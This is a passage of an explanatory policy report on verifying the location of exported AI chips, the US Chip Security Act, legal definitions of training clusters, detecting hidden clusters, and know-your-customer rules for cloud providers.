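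The statistical estimate is also easier to cheat, because it assumes the owner's connection is typical. An unusually direct private line could make a distant chip look closer than it is. The regulator can prevent this by using the physical limit, which applies to every connection, but the area where the chip might be is then larger.

### What the check takes for granted

The server measures its distance from the chip's private key, so if somebody copied the key out of an H100 in China, a computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place within a few milliseconds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI hardware, argues that better physical protection of the key would make the check much more trustworthy than it is on existing chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying a chip by measurable quirks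 of its hardware instead of by a key.

The landmark servers also have to give true times, because an attacker who controlled enough of them could move the estimated location by hundreds of kilometres. The unsigned plan would therefore use a calculation that still works if a minority of the servers give false times. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The paper also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

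Without that information the check has a large gap, because a chip that is in a crate or disconnected from the network can't reply. A smuggler who diverts a server on its way to Malaysia doesn't have to fake a reply, and the regulator finds out only if somebody expected the chip to report from Malaysia by a certain date. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities have monitored chips in transit by hiding physical trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, sometimes inside the servers themselves.

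IAPS expects the check to deter companies that fear being caught, including many that would cheat if it were easy. It does not expect the check to stop a government that will spend heavily and doesn't mind being discovered, though such a government would have to keep up the deception for as long as it used the chips. CSET agrees that timing combined with physical inspection is the best option available, and ranks timing above video and mail-in inspections, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Both groups would treat a failed check as a reason to send an inspector, not as proof of smuggling.

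The check also doesn't detect remote use, since a Chinese company can rent access to a chip that is still where it should be.

### What companies have built

The basic method works on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a successful demonstration that used servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. This suggests that a regulator could rent much of the network instead of building it. Transformer gives no accuracy figure and doesn't name the team that ran the demonstration. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can sign a timed challenge with its existing hardware, but it doesn't show how often the check would fail in ordinary data centres when a chip's reported location is true, or how well it would withstand an attack.

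Nvidia confirmed in late 2025 that it was developing a version of its own, as part of optional software that helps data centres manage their accelerators. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and was due first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. They report no independent measurement of its accuracy. Because a smuggler can leave an optional tool off, it is most useful to honest owners who want to prove where their chips are.

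On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, according to a report by Maggie Eastland in Business Standard. The software can track the location of processors for American government audits. Its use would no longer be voluntary for these buyers, but Nvidia would still both sell the chips and supply the evidence of their location. CSET wants an independent operator to supply that evidence because of this conflict of interest.

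In March 2026 the trade association SIA called the tracking duties in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, SIA's best-known member, told him in private technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make his account easy to believe. SIA's claim that the duties are "untested" is stronger, if it means that tracking has not been tested across many countries and thousands of data centres.

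### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is an American bill that would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check that nobody has diverted them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

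The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its sponsors have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the act had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the package.

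The details below come from the latest full public text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Bill Huizenga, the House bill's Republican sponsor, offered on 28 June. The final version may differ.

The bill covers advanced chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090, along with related entries and close equivalents, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network switch chips are exempt. The main duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 would not need a new mechanism until somebody transferred it, although the Secretary of Commerce could still verify its location and owner.

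**Required mechanism.** Within a year of enactment, the Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion to countries under an American arms embargo or others the Secretary names. The definition includes four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable body, under strict conditions about control of the chips
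- the timed check with a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing

The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the bill doesn't require location reporting for every chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, that any chip leaving the United States should be tagged, is broader than the bill's text.

**The duty to report diversion** has become weaker. The bill as introduced would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August also made notification mandatory. In the June 2026 text, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so the Secretary could leave it out. If included, the requirement could apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a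 chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. This would cover a chip that had merely stopped responding, even if the exporter had no evidence of diversion.

**Kill switches.** The bill may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The bill also doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the chip for location checks.

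The Secretary would also gain the power to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and to make companies supply the information. Such a record would be close to the registry that Convergence Analysis thought would need new legal powers over foreign transfers. A Secretary could choose never to keep one.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Rehman reports having no legal background, but the point is sound. The word "periodic" doesn't forbid surprise visits, though, so the Secretary could fix this in the final rule.

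### Would it make chips less secure?

Critics worry that an official way of contacting a chip would also give attackers a way in. They compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read private messages. The comparison is weak for the timed check, because the server needs a signature and a time, not access to the customer's data or model. The H100 prototype suggests that the chip's existing identity key is enough for this check.

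CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's effect, though, when it says that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The bill doesn't prohibit a later government from demanding a kill switch, which an opponent might fear.

The added software also carries ordinary security risks. Data centres commonly block unexpected outside traffic, so an owner would have to let the landmarks' messages through. A database with the location of every exported accelerator would be worth stealing. The bill directs the Secretary to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing later, enhanced mechanisms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design that could reveal less, in which the device measures its own distance from a landmark without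 identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area. No published test of the H100 prototype shows whether a full system would be safe, so outside testers should try to attack the first version before BIS makes it compulsory.

Some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons. They couldn't use the timed check, but the bill would let the Secretary accept audits or company statements from them instead.

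### Would foreign buyers accept it, and who would pay?

Industry groups also argue that customers abroad will distrust chips that report to Americans and will buy elsewhere. Transformer names Huawei as the likely beneficiary, though it was still far behind in quality and scale in 2025. Supporters answer that reliable checks would let the United States sell to countries where it now restricts sales for fear of smuggling. The bill gives this argument modest support by requiring the Secretary to report any recommendations for relaxing export rules on chips with security mechanisms, but it does not require the government to relax those rules.

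The bill requires the regulations to explain how they apply in countries with laws on data privacy or on keeping data within their borders, and to allow flexibility where needed. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and further conditions were met. Timing experiments can't show whether buyers would be satisfied, which is a commercial question.

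Cost is easier to estimate. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. If the network served a million chips, the higher figure would be $12.50 per chip a year. CSET calls the likely cost feasible but not trivial. Another complaint is about time, since a major change to a chip's design can take two to three years. The bill's rule on hardware changes addresses much of this complaint, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a software rollout could take as little as six months.

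These sums leave out the work of following up failed checks, which could cost more than the servers. Suppose BIS checks a million chips abroad, of which 1% are in China, and 2% of the honest ones keep failing because of firewalls or poor connections. Even if every diverted chip fails, there would be 10,000 real cases and 19,800 false alarms, so only about one failure in three would be a diverted chip. BIS wouldn't need 29,800 visits, because chips in the same building share a connection and tend to fail together. An inspector who finds a badly configured firewall could clear thousands of chips in an afternoon.

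## Telling which chips form one training cluster

A location check can't show whether 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian building form one cluster or a hundred clusters of 100. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, about half its rated 8-bit speed, a cluster of 10,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days, while a cluster of 100 would need more than three years.

A regulator therefore needs evidence of how the chips are connected and a definition of which connections make them one cluster. American officials and legislators wrote three such definitions in 2023 and 2024, but none is in force.

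### Three legal definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) temporarily defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

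"Transitively connected" means the connection can run through other machines. If machine A has a fast enough link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins A to C. One fast link between two halls can therefore make them a single cluster, and removing it separates them again.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). It would raise the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and drop the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It would also measure computing speed "without sparsity", so, as with TPP, Nvidia's doubled figure would not count.

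The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), a safety bill for large AI models, kept the 100 Gbit/s threshold but also left out the single data centre requirement. It used the definition to decide which operators had to check their customers, and did not create a register of clusters.

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
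| Peak operations per second | 10²⁰ | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity | At least 10²⁰ |
| Single data centre required | Yes | No | No |
| Duty | Report the cluster | Notify BIS every quarter | Check certain customers |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The order's entry in the AGORA legal database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct.

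### How many H100s make 10²⁰ operations per second

The number of chips needed is the threshold divided by each chip's peak speed. At the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, it is

10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips.

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold doubles to about 101,000. None of the three texts specifies a bit length. A company with 70,000 H100s would be above the threshold by the first calculation but below it at 16 bits. TPP avoids this problem because it includes bit length.

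Even the lower figure is about 67 times the 758 H100s that reach the remote-access rule's threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, well below that figure, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. The executive order separately required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the developer would have had to report the model even though nobody would have had to report the cluster.

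BIS expected its proposed rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Companies would have emailed BIS each quarter about their plans for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. The proposal required the questions to cover certain topics, all of which concerned models or general security risks. The list did not include a cluster's location, which the order had called for, but BIS could still have asked about it because the list was a minimum.

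The rule would have applied to people in the United States and to American citizens and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. A Malaysian company with 60,000 H100s in Malaysia would not have had to report them. These duties could have given BIS a useful list of the biggest American clusters, but not of the biggest clusters worldwide.

### Evidence that chips belong together

A report of a cluster is only a claim, and an inspector would want to check it. Several kinds of evidence could help:

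| Evidence | What it shows | Who holds it | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and rack inventory | Which chips are in which rack | Owner or site operator | Routine company record |
| Network layout | Which racks can exchange data, and how fast | Operator | Routine company record |
| Network taps | Which machines do exchange data | The inspecting body | Proposed |
| Signed lists of neighbours | Which chips have links to each other | The chips, through the operator | A possible extension of existing identity checks |
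| Timing and bandwidth tests | A minimum speed for the connection | Whoever runs the test | A possible check |
| Power draw | Whether parts of a site work in step | Operator and electricity company | Meters are routine; their use as evidence is a proposal |
| Site inspection | Racks, cables and switches on one day | Inspectors | In use for nuclear sites; proposed for AI agreements |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Governments and commercial firms | In use for finding large sites |

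An inventory is easy to obtain, but the servers on it are weak evidence of whether the chips form one training cluster. H100 servers commonly come with a 400 Gbit/s network card for each accelerator, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The switches and optical cables between the racks are better evidence. Joining 1,250 servers into one fast network takes layers of expensive switches, which an owner who wanted a hundred small clusters wouldn't need.

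The network layout, meaning the cabling plan and the switch settings, is the most direct evidence an operator already has of which chips form one training cluster. An inspector can follow the cables but can't see the settings, which the operator can change in minutes.

A network tap would get around this by recording the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or single chips. The inspectors and the inspected country would both examine the devices first, so neither would have to trust the other's hardware. Tapping every connection would mean redesigning networking hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. The taps would also be useless for this purpose if the traffic were encrypted and nobody shared the key.

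Chips could in principle supply the evidence themselves. The H100 can already sign a statement of its identity. If each chip also signed a list of the chips it could reach, a regulator could piece together the whole network from the lists. But accelerators in different servers communicate through network cards and switches, so those would have to sign too. Otherwise the operator could leave some connected chips off the list.

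Timing tests work less well for identifying clusters than for checking a chip's location. An owner can't make a chip seem closer to a landmark server than it is, because the signal would have to travel faster than light, but can make two halls seem unconnected by slowing the link between them. Moving a terabyte between the halls takes 20 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and over 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. A 20-second transfer would prove that the fast link exists, but a 13-minute transfer might mean that the operator had temporarily limited its speed. The test is therefore useful when a company wants to prove that it has a big cluster, perhaps to a customer, but poor at catching a company that wants to hide one.

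Power readings have a similar weakness. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly stop calculating to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. If the power use of two halls rose and fell in step for weeks, their chips would probably be training the same model. But these swings strain the electricity supply, so operators already have reason to smooth them out.

Inspections would be most useful if they began before a data centre opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

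Another approach is to limit the network instead of measuring it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included limits on how fast chips can exchange data. If the hardware enforced such a limit, an inspector would need to check the limit rather than every cable. But the limit would also hurt ordinary customers, many of whom need fast networks for work that regulators don't want to stop.

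### Tenants, rewiring and split rentals

The three legal definitions measure what a network could do, which may be quite different from its current use. If a cloud company connects 60,000 H100s in one building and divides them equally among 60 tenants, the chips are one cluster under all three definitions, although no tenant can train on more than 1,000 of them. This is sensible if the regulator wants to know what the owner could do, because the company could rent the whole network to a single customer next month, but it doesn't help identify who is training a large model now.

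The regulator has a harder problem when one developer rents chips from several cloud companies. It could rent 10,000 H100s from each of six. If none of the six has a cluster above the threshold, none has to report anything, and neither does the developer, because it doesn't possess the hardware. Only the developer's own accounts would show that it controls 60,000 chips.

An owner can move a cluster above or below the threshold by rewiring it. Two separate halls with 30,000 H100s each have peak speeds of about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the threshold, but a fast link between them would create a single cluster almost a fifth above it. An owner could wait to connect the halls until after the inspectors left. Under BIS's proposal, an honest owner would have had to disclose the plan up to six months ahead, because the proposal covered clusters that companies intended to acquire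 or develop.

If the owner is dishonest, inspectors would need to leave monitoring equipment at the site. Tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors use, could record a technician laying new cable. The cameras would miss a change in the switch settings, so a site with spare cables already in place would also need network taps or frequent unannounced visits.

### Training across distant sites

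The definitions also assume that a large training run needs a fast network between all its chips. That is mostly true within a site but becoming less true between sites. In the simplest arrangement for training across sites, each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly shares its changes with the others. The sites can share changes after every training step or only after hundreds of steps.

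Suppose one step takes t seconds, the sites exchange changes after every H steps, and an exchange takes c seconds. If the chips wait while the data is moving, the share of time they lose is

W = c / (Ht + c).

A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending that much over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 112 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after each one, they lose 92% of their time to the transfer. With an exchange every 100 steps they lose 10%, and with one every 500 steps about 2%. These percentages don't account for the copies of the model drifting apart between exchanges, which may make the model learn less from the same amount of computation.

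In this example, a 10 Gbit/s link is enough for two sites to train one model together. The executive order and SB 1047 set the threshold for a single cluster at 100 Gbit/s, and BIS's proposal at 300 Gbit/s, so all three would treat the sites as separate clusters.

Google has already trained a leading model, Gemini 2.5 (released in 2025), across more than one data centre. It used several groups of 8,960 of its own accelerators, and each group has roughly the computing power of 4,000 H100s. Google reported that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and most of the lost time went to handling faults rather than waiting for distant sites. The executive order would have counted each data centre separately.

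Training over ordinary internet connections is much further behind. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The company reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of the executive order's threshold for reporting a model.

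A regulator interested in the largest models should therefore worry more about big companies with several data centres and private fibre between them than about volunteers on the internet. Dropping the single-data-centre condition improved coverage of such companies. The November 2026 rule, which refers to "linked data centers", goes further.

Baker and colleagues drop the network test. They count thousands of high-end chips under one organisation's control as a large cluster, even if the chips are in many places. This definition covers chips joined by slow links, which the network test misses, and would also catch the developer who rents from six companies if "control" includes renting. But it is much broader, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it also covers chips used to answer users' questions all over the world and never for training.

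### Accounting for declared clusters

Proposals for international agreements on AI usually begin with declarations, which inspectors then check. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a declaration can be incomplete. A country may declare a cluster but omit some of the work done on it, or it may omit the cluster itself.

The check on a declared cluster is called compute accounting. The operator lists its large users and how much computing power each one had, and inspectors check whether the total matches what the machines could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared work adds up to only 6.5 million, and power readings show that the chips were busy all month, 700,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is about what 970 chips could supply in the month.

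An operator could hide the gap by claiming that the declared work took longer than it did. Inspectors would therefore also look for jobs that seem too slow for the hardware and for chips that use more power than their declared work needs. Baker and colleagues propose fitting sensors for this to racks or single chips, though they expect the readings to be imprecise, especially with only one sensor per rack.

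The imprecision matters more at a larger site. If the error is 5%, an operator with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough to count as a large cluster under Baker and colleagues' definition. They conclude that such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. They also warn that many of the technical methods they describe have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner.

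### Finding undeclared clusters

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of where chips are. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also require owners to declare clusters above a threshold to their own government. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that threshold is 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers.

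The draft treaty points out that large data centres and their power lines are easy to see from space, and that inspectors could visit any building with unusually high electricity use. This is right for large clusters, but the treaty's threshold is far below what those methods can find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for some 10,000 H100s. At about one kilowatt per chip, the thresholds compare as follows:

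| Threshold | Number of H100s | Approximate power | Above the satellite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second, as in the 2023 order | 50,500 | 50 MW | Yes |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | 758 | 0.8 MW | No |
| Licensing threshold in a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre (10¹⁸ operations per second) | 505 | 0.5 MW | No |
| Draft treaty | 16 | 0.016 MW | No |

Cooling equipment makes large clusters easier to recognise from outside than small ones. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, yet it needs cooling towers or chillers that normally serve a much larger building. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning.

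The 10-megawatt figure is based on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Data centres run day and night, so their electricity demand is unusually steady, but so is that of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Electricity records showing a steady load of 10 megawatts are therefore a reason to visit a building, but not proof that it contains accelerators.

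Public sources can still reveal a good deal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips by looking only for large sites, and had traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, about twenty times the size at which the 2023 order would have required an owner to report a cluster.

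Hiding a cluster of that size would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they don't rule out that a government could hide 10,000 to 100,000 if it worked at it. It could build underground, for instance, or disguise the building as a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of building underwater, so a government that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the project.

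Evidence from people and purchase records becomes more important as clusters get smaller. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would probably use fewer people, and AI systems may take over some of the work, but builders and technicians would still know about the site. Tracking chips from the factory doesn't depend on the size of a building. If every new chip went into a monitored data centre, inspectors would only have to search for hidden clusters built from chips that existed when the agreement began.

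## What knowing the customer would require of a cloud provider

A developer that rents its chips has no data center of its own for satellites to spot, but it must deal with the cloud provider that runs the cluster. The provider bills the developer, so it has at least a name and a means of payment. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which are modeled on those in banking, would require the provider to check whether the name is real, find out who is behind the customer, and report certain customers to the government. BIS and the California Legislature each drafted such rules for cloud providers in 2024.

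### How banks do it

American banks have know-your-customer (KYC) duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, which target money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes these duties and proposes a version for cloud companies.

Suppose a trading company wants to open a bank account. The bank identifies the company by recording its name, address and registration number, and verifies these against documents or a public register. The bank also looks for the beneficial owners, usually anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It assesses the risk, and asks more questions if, say, the money comes from a country with weak controls. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for payments that don't fit the customer's business and reports suspicious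 ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

The reporting duty achieved little until the government enforced it. From 1972 to 1985, regulators let banks ignore it, and most did. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums across several days or accounts to avoid being reported. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

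Regulators are still extending the model to new businesses. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (Federal Register, 2026) proposes requiring companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, to identify their customers.

### From bank accounts to rented chips

Each step has a counterpart in cloud computing, but none carries over perfectly:

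| Step | What a cloud provider would do | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Record the customer's name, address and payment details | One account may serve hundreds of people the provider never deals with |
| Verify | Check documents and registers | Many providers have only ever asked for an email address and a means of payment |
| Find the beneficial owner | Trace the people who own or control the customer | Export rules depend on where the parent company has its headquarters |
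| Assess risk | Compare the customer with a high-risk profile | Banks have decades of laundering cases to learn from |
| Monitor | Watch for unexpected growth or changes in use | The provider may be unable to see what the chips are computing |
| Report | Tell the government about high-risk customers | Cloud computing has no equivalent of FinCEN |

Cloud providers differ most from banks in what they can monitor. A bank carries out every transfer, so it knows the amount, the payer and the payee. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but often has only indirect evidence of what the customer used them for.

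Banks also get more help than cloud providers do. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards for banks and names countries with poor safeguards. The Egmont Group lets 166 national financial intelligence units share information. A cloud provider in Virginia has no similar way to learn that a customer has already caused trouble in Singapore.

In other ways the cloud provider has the easier job. Anyone with a bank account might launder money, but few customers can pay for a large training run. The provider can also cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has shipped. Cutting off access is less useful once training has finished, because the customer may already have downloaded the model.

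### Egan and Heim's proposal

Renting chips to Chinese companies was still unrestricted in 2023. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to push customers towards foreign clouds. They wanted the government to find out who was using large amounts of computing power and then restrict particular customers.

The scheme would apply to cloud providers with enough chips to take a customer past a set threshold. At the time of the proposal, these were mostly large companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. The scheme could also cover companies that train on their own chips, though this would probably need a new executive order.

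**The threshold** is a total number of operations, initially the amount that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The government would revise it regularly. Providers bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, so they can calculate the most a customer could have computed:

operations ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second.

An H100 can perform at most 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations in an hour, so a customer would need at least 14 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or 7 million and 11.2 million chip-hours in this case. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

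A provider can't tell from a customer's bill how much of the computing went into one model. Including experiments and failed attempts, a developer can use two to four times as much computing as the final training run takes. The threshold therefore identifies customers who could have trained a large model, though some of them won't have. According to the proposal, there should be few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

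**The information collected** would include the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number, directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would record the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would choose the threshold, define high-risk profiles and punish providers that ignored the rules. A customer might match a profile because it was on a sanctions list, because nobody could tell where its money came from, or because it wanted far more computing power than current leading models need. Providers would report these customers, and the government could order them to suspend service. Providers would also need a licence to supply above-threshold computing power to anyone on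 the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions.

### The argument for the duty

The case for KYC on large rentals depends on five claims:

1. Powerful models need a lot of computing power.
2. Developers rent much of it.
3. Providers can find out who the renters are.
4. Someone can act on the information.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost.

Computing power is a good guide to which new models are likely to be the most capable, but a poor guide to danger in general. Egan and Heim themselves cite a drug-discovery model that raised concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much computing power. Training methods also improve, so each year a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The government can lower the threshold, but the rules then cover more customers who are doing something harmless. A scheme based on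 computing power could therefore spot the newest and largest models, but it wouldn't keep a particular dangerous ability out of everybody's hands for long.

Google, Meta and SpaceX train mostly on their own groups' chips, and checks on cloud customers would miss that work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and together account for about 48% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers. Regulators already know who these two companies are, so a know-your-customer duty would be most useful for identifying customers they had never heard of, such as a new developer or a front for a foreign army. Nobody has published a count of such customers, so it is hard to say how much the duty would reveal.

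Commenters on the federal plan warned that skilled attackers would get past identity checks. A developer could also copy the bank customers and split its work among six providers, just as it could to stay below a cluster threshold. Each provider would see only a sixth of its chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which entries appear on both their lists without seeing the rest. They acknowledge that antitrust law might be an obstacle. The method would catch a developer that used the same name with all six providers, but it would miss one that used six shell companies unless the lists also included matching owners or payment details. Splitting has a drawback for the developer, which gets six separate clusters instead of one. To get a single large cluster, it must usually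 negotiate with a sales team, and a false identity is harder to keep up in a negotiation than on a web form.

To stop a training run, the government would need the customer's name before the run ended. The federal draft gave providers 15 days to report a foreign training run, counted from the transaction or from when they learned of it. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s takes less than 12 days, so a provider that discovered the purpose halfway through could meet the deadline after the run had ended. A run ten times as large on the same chips would take months, which leaves time to intervene. The government would also need people who understood the reports, and Egan and Heim concede that it would start out knowing much less than the companies it supervised.

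Whether the duty is worth its cost depends mainly on how many customers it covers. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, which would be far too much for a scheme meant to find a few large training runs. But a provider already negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars can ask who owns the customer at little extra expense. The case for the duty is sound for a small number of very large rentals but much weaker for every cloud account, and the federal draft covered nearly all foreign accounts.

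### The federal draft of January 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. The checks were aimed at hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could identify them. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 added foreign resellers and large AI training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders.

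The draft would have applied to American companies that sell or resell infrastructure as a service. It did not count their foreign subsidiaries as American providers. Each provider would have had to maintain a written customer identification programme and certify it to the government every year. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and beneficial owners, then form a "reasonable belief" about who they really were. It could verify identities with documents, other methods or both. BIS did not include national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

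The identity checks had no minimum size, so they applied equally to a foreign customer with 10,000 H100s and to one with a free trial of a single server. A provider could get an exemption from the checks by running an approved anti-abuse programme, but it would still have had to report training runs.

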